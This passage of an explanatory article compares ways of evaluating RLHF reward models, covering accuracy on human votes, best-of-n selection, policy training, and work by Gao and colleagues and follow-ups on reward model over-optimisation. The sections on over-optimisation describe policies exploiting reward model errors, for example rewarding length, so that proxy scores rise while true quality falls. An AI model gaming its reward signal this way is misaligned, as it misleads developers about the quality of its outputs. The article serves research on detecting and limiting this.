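| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

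The best trained model gained 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the reward models produced no improvement. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, had the lowest result, although the bottom four results have overlapping margins of error of about 10 points.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by the kinds of prompt where it did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

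How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no relation to how accurately it judged individual answers. Skywork 27B came closest to the users' ranking of the chatbots but was the least accurate on individual answers. As with the speech predictors, a good ranking of whole systems is weak evidence that a model can compare answers from the same system.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench. The differences between their scores were therefore small and could easily rank the models in the wrong order by chance. The negative correlation is no evidence that a higher RewardBench score means a worse reward model.

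Nine reward models are also too few for a precise estimate. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.77 in a sample of nine is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95. The team also compared many measures, and the highest correlation among many tends to overstate the true one. The benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena, so part of the correlation may reflect what this website's users like. When the team corrected the ratings for style, their correlation with accuracy on votes fell slightly, while accuracy on correct answers predicted them as well as before.

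### Choosing an answer and training a policy

Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models in a simpler use, best-of-n sampling, in which a developer generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Each model picked from 16 answers to each question in seven tests, which included mathematics, code and general knowledge. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

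This is good evidence that accuracy matters for best-of-n, partly because the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent. But the benchmark and the later tests measure nearly the same skill, picking a good answer out of a few. Most of the tests also have correct answers, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the models match people's tastes.

The relationship was weaker when the team used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies about equally well. The best policy slightly outperformed a version trained with DPO, which scored 60.3.

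Some of the most accurate reward models produced poor policies when the reward model and the policy had started from different language models, even ones from the same family. This also happened, to a lesser extent, when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they used other benchmarks to predict the results. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model.

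### Measuring over-optimisation

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also can't show what happens when a policy is optimized for high scores. Stiennon's policies and Ibarz's Atari agents both reached a point where the reward model's scores rose while real quality fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later measured this systematically.

Gao and colleagues used Ouyang's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because asking people to judge thousands of policies would have cost too much. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

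They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. The table uses α = 1 and two made-up values of β to show what the first formula implies.

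| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at about 148 answers, and choosing from more lowers it. Halving β moves the peak beyond the end of the table. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

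Larger reward models had a lower β, so policies could optimise against them further before quality fell. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Larger policies gained less from optimisation against the reward model but did not over-optimise sooner. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn this result may depend on their settings.

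They explain the losses by two kinds of error. Some errors are random noise, and choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Noise of this kind reduces the gain but does not make higher-scoring answers worse on average. The gold score falls only if the reward model is also systematically wrong about answers unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

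Collecting new comparisons during training should reduce the second kind of error. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, raises the final gold score by βd log k, but they did not test this formula.

The gold model is a reward model with the same basic architecture as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want. Both would make over-optimisation worse with human raters than it was in this experiment.

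### Later tests of the formulas

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found over-optimisation in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

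Gao's team found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then chose from up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and they recorded the highest gold score it reached. This peak score equaled a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

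The rule has a simple explanation. M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is about σ√(2 log N) better than average. Even perfect use of the comparisons can't identify an answer much better than that. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over the original policy can't exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

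where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further brings no benefit and invites over-optimisation, so the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

This growth is very slow. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 3.21 to 3.55. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the data support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies or use human labels.

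They also repeated the test with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the peak still followed much the same curve. The gold model defines quality in this experiment, but 33.6% of these labels differed from its own ranking, so its accuracy on them would be only 66.4%. A very good reward model can therefore have low accuracy on noisy labels.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

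*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. A policy gradient makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If all the answers a policy tends to write get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

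Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model P ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, while reward model Q swaps the order of the two worst.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Pairs in the right order | Initial rate of improvement in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | – | – |
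| Reward model P | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3 of 3 | 0.0011 |
| Reward model Q | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.0389 |

The policy initially improves 35 times as fast with Q. (The last column is the slope of the true reward along each model's gradient, when the policy has one adjustable number per answer.)

In this example, multiplying P's scores by 50 would solve the problem, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. But rescaling can't help if almost all of a policy's answers get exactly the same score. The variance of the scores depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the same reward model may give one policy clear guidance and another almost none. Razin and colleagues conclude that the best reward model differs from policy to policy, and that no benchmark can identify it from accuracy alone. Malik and colleagues' results with mismatched language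 models fit this conclusion but don't show that low variance was the cause.

### When accuracy is still a useful test

Frick's and Malik's experiments both support using accuracy to reject weak reward models. Measuring accuracy takes far less compute than training a policy, and a reward model that can't tell good answers from bad ones gives a policy little to learn from. Gao and colleagues also found some evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger network. Unlike accuracy, held-out loss reflects the reward model's confidence as well as how it ranks the answers.

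Accuracy is much less useful for choosing among good reward models. Malik's policies stopped improving once the reward model's score passed a moderate level, and NVIDIA saw the same above a RewardBench score of about 90.

Developers can make the test more informative by running it on pairs of answers from the policy they plan to train, with new human choices and several raters for at least some pairs. The repeated labels show how high accuracy could go, and developers can check whether the reward model's scores vary enough across the policy's answers to guide training. They still have to repeat the test during training, because over-optimisation appears only in answers that the policy can't yet write when the first test is run.
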